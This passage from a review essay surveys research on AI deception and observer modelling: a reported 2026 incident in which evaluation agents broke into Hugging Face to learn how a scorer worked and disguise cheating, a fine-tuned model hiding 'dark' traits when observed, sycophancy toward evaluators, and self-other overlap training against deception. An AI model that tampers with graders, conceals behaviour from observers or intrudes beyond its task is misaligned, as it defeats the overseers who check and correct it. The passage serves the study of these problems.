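In a larger incident in 2026, the observer being modeled was a program. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI preparing METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, according to a summary by one of the investigators (Greenblatt, 2026). The reason agents most often gave for joining the attack was to learn how the evaluation's automated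 scorer worked, so that they could trick it or tamper with it.

These agents looked for information about their observer, which o1-preview rarely did in the persuasion game. After reading a paper about the evaluation, agents wrongly feared that the scorer would fail them for obvious cheating, and they worked hard to make their cheating look legitimate. A more accurate model of the scorer would have given them less reason to disguise the cheating, but no less reason to cheat. Greenblatt reports that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

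*ANCHOR* (2026) comes closer to testing sensitivity to a human audience. It fine-tuned a large Qwen model on 598 examples of responses with "dark" traits, such as manipulativeness and lack of empathy. The model then took a personality questionnaire, first under standard conditions and again after being told that the results were for internal use only and that it could be as honest as possible. It reported fewer dark traits under standard conditions, with a gap of 1.04 points. An ordinary Qwen model told to play a character with these traits showed no such difference.

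The paper concludes that the fine-tuned model conceals its traits when someone observes it. But the two conditions differ in more than the audience, because only one invites honesty. A better test would be to tell the model to be honest in both conditions and change only who will read the answers.

*Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research by Zhu, Zhang and Wang, which found that the language model Mistral 7B can internally represent its own beliefs and those of others. This is more direct evidence than evaluation awareness that a language model can represent another mind, but it does not show that the model uses these representations to mislead its overseers.

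Behavioural tests have given mixed results. Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, argue that success on social tasks does not show that a model understands how mental states cause behaviour. Ackerman (2026), in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, found that reasoning models could model others and readily engaged in strategic deception. These results concern different models, so they may both be right. The argument for concern requires only that a system can predict which answers an overseer will accept.

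### Withholding information about people and oversight

One possible remedy is to keep information about people out of training. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest that an AI trained in a computer-generated world would be much less likely to develop models of humans than one trained on human text and video. This probably would not prevent deception if the task rewarded it, since Pluribus and Ataraxos learned to bluff without studying human games.

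Withholding information does remove some ways to deceive, such as exploiting a particular player's habits, but neither program needed those to win.

Developers of language models could try the narrower step of removing documents about how they test and monitor models. In the Hugging Face incident, agents got a false idea about the scorer from a published paper, so withholding the paper might have prevented some of their attempts to disguise cheating. But the agents also tried other ways of finding out how the scorer worked, and a system that gets enough feedback can learn about its observers without reading about them. Williams and colleagues' chatbot learned which users to target even when the only clue was their favourite colour, and DeMP learned from an observer's predictions after every trip.

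Withholding should therefore work best for checks that never give the system feedback, such as a test that developers use once and do not train on. None of these results tests withholding directly. A direct test would compare two language models whose training differed only in whether it included documents about oversight, and measure how often each model tried to deceive and how often it succeeded.

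### Telling the model who is judging

Harris and colleagues' method, *evaluation-conditioned training*, adds a description of the evaluator to each training prompt instead of withholding that information. After training, developers describe a better evaluator than any the model trained with and hope that the model behaves accordingly. In the SmartVault example, a reporter that can only simulate a judge might still answer truthfully if its developers asked it to simulate one who had seen everything.

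In one experiment, a small Qwen model had to say whether a user's answer to an addition problem was right. Correcting a wrong answer earned 1 point. Agreeing with it earned between 0.5 and 1.5 points, depending on the evaluator's suggestibility, which the prompt described. The researchers then tested the model with a description of an evaluator who was not suggestible at all.

| Training | Wrongly agreed with the user | Accuracy |
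|---|---|---|
| No description of the evaluator | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Descriptions assigned at random | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Correct descriptions | 21.6% | 73.8% |

The average does not show how much the training runs differed. In six of the nine runs with correct descriptions, the model learned to respond strongly to them, and in the other three it stayed sycophantic. The task also favoured the method, because every evaluator with a suggestibility below 1 rewarded correcting the user more than agreeing. The model had therefore already trained with some evaluators who rewarded honesty, and the test required it to go a little further in the same direction.

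In a second experiment, Harris and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on politically slanted articles, each labelled with its slant. When they then asked for unbiased writing, 64.8% of its responses were even-handed, compared with 49.8% for a model trained without labels. Before any of this training, the figure was 82.0%, so the labels prevented a little under half of the drop. The grader was a language model from the same family as the one that wrote the articles, so Harris and colleagues treat the result as only an indication.

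A model trained with this method might also ignore the ideal evaluator in the prompt if it could infer from other clues that its real overseer was careless. In the addition task, the trained model had learned to adjust its honesty to its evaluator, agreeing with more wrong answers when the description implied a more permissive one. Harris and colleagues acknowledge that the method could preserve hidden failures under weak oversight.

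### Training for self-other overlap

Carauleanu and colleagues try to make a system less inclined to deceive while leaving it able to understand other people. Their method was inspired by research on empathy, which suggests that people represent themselves and others with partly overlapping brain activity. *Self-other overlap* is the similarity between a model's internal activity when it processes something about itself and when it processes the same thing about someone else.

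The method for increasing the overlap in language models uses pairs of prompts about stealing an object. In one, the model has the goal of stealing it and must suggest a room to itself. In the other, Bob has that goal and the model must suggest a room to him. Training reduces the average squared difference between a single layer's activity on the two prompts, and does not reward any particular answer.

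They tested the models on a version of Hagendorff's burglar task in which the model also wants to steal the expensive object. They then tried two less similar stories, one about a treasure hunt and one about escaping from a locked house. The table gives the percentage of deceptive answers before and after training.

| Model | Burglar | Treasure hunt | Escape room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 73.6 → 17.3 | 100 → 99.7 | 98.8 → 59.2 |
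| Gemma, 27 billion | 100 → 9.4 | 100 → 0 | 98.8 → 6.6 |
| CalmeRys, 78 billion | 100 → 2.7 | 99.6 → 0 | 100 → 0.5 |

Asking the models to be honest with Bob had almost no effect. The training transferred well in the two larger models but poorly in Mistral, which kept deceiving in nearly every treasure hunt. Mistral's baseline deception rate also seems to depend on the details of the test, since the workshop version of the paper reports 95.2% before training and 15.9% afterwards.

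Another test checked whether the models could still tell Bob's beliefs from their own. The model and Bob had seen the same object in different places, and the model had to say where Bob thought it was. Mistral and Gemma still answered every question correctly, and CalmeRys answered 95.2% correctly. The training therefore greatly reduced deception in these tests, but the models could still represent a simple false belief. This is evidence against the idea that a system must lose its observer model to become more honest. It also fits the finding in *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* (Kim, Street and colleagues, 2026) that a model's ability to reason about minds can be separated from its tendency to attribute a mind to itself.

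The survey *AI Deception* claims that developers cannot remove deception from a model without damaging its core intelligence. Here, removing it reduced performance only slightly. On a general conversation test scored out of 10, Mistral's score hardly changed, while Gemma's fell from 8.81 to 8.40 and CalmeRys's from 8.96 to 8.5. But the deception was very simple, so this does not show that more complex kinds could be removed with as little loss.

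It is less certain that greater overlap caused the improvement. Gemma had no more overlap after training than before on the researchers' first measure, which covered all layers. They found a change only when they measured a different part of the network. The models' answers also have a simpler explanation. Someone who wants the expensive object would send himself to the room that contains it, so training the model to process Bob's case in the same way may teach it to name that room whoever asks.

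A second experiment used reinforcement learning. A blue agent knows which of two landmarks is the goal, and a red agent that doesn't know follows it. Blue earns a reward for luring red to the wrong landmark. Carauleanu and colleagues compared blue's internal activity when red was out of sight, $A_{\text{self}}$, with its activity when they edited red into view, $A_{\text{other}}$, and trained it to reduce

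$$\text{MSE}(A_{\text{self}}, A_{\text{other}}) + \text{MSE}(v_{\text{current}}, v_{\text{baseline}}),$$

where MSE is the mean squared difference and $v$ is the agent's velocity. The second term keeps the agent's movements close to those of the original deceptive agent, so that it does not lose its other skills. Blue went on receiving the reward for deception throughout, yet it ended up behaving much like an agent that had never had a reason to deceive.

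In this game, however, the first term trains blue to respond to a visible red agent as if red were absent. An agent that ignores its observer cannot adapt its behaviour to mislead or help it. The same point applies to the paper's finding that overlap distinguished deceptive from honest agents with 94% to 100% accuracy. The honest agent went straight to the goal whether or not red was watching, so there was little reason for its activity to change when red appeared.

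Carauleanu and colleagues note that their tests are simple and propose trying the method on models that hide their intentions over long periods. A quicker test would use Hagendorff's forewarned burglar, who avoids whichever room the model points out. A model that had only learned to name the room with the expensive object would send him to the wrong room.
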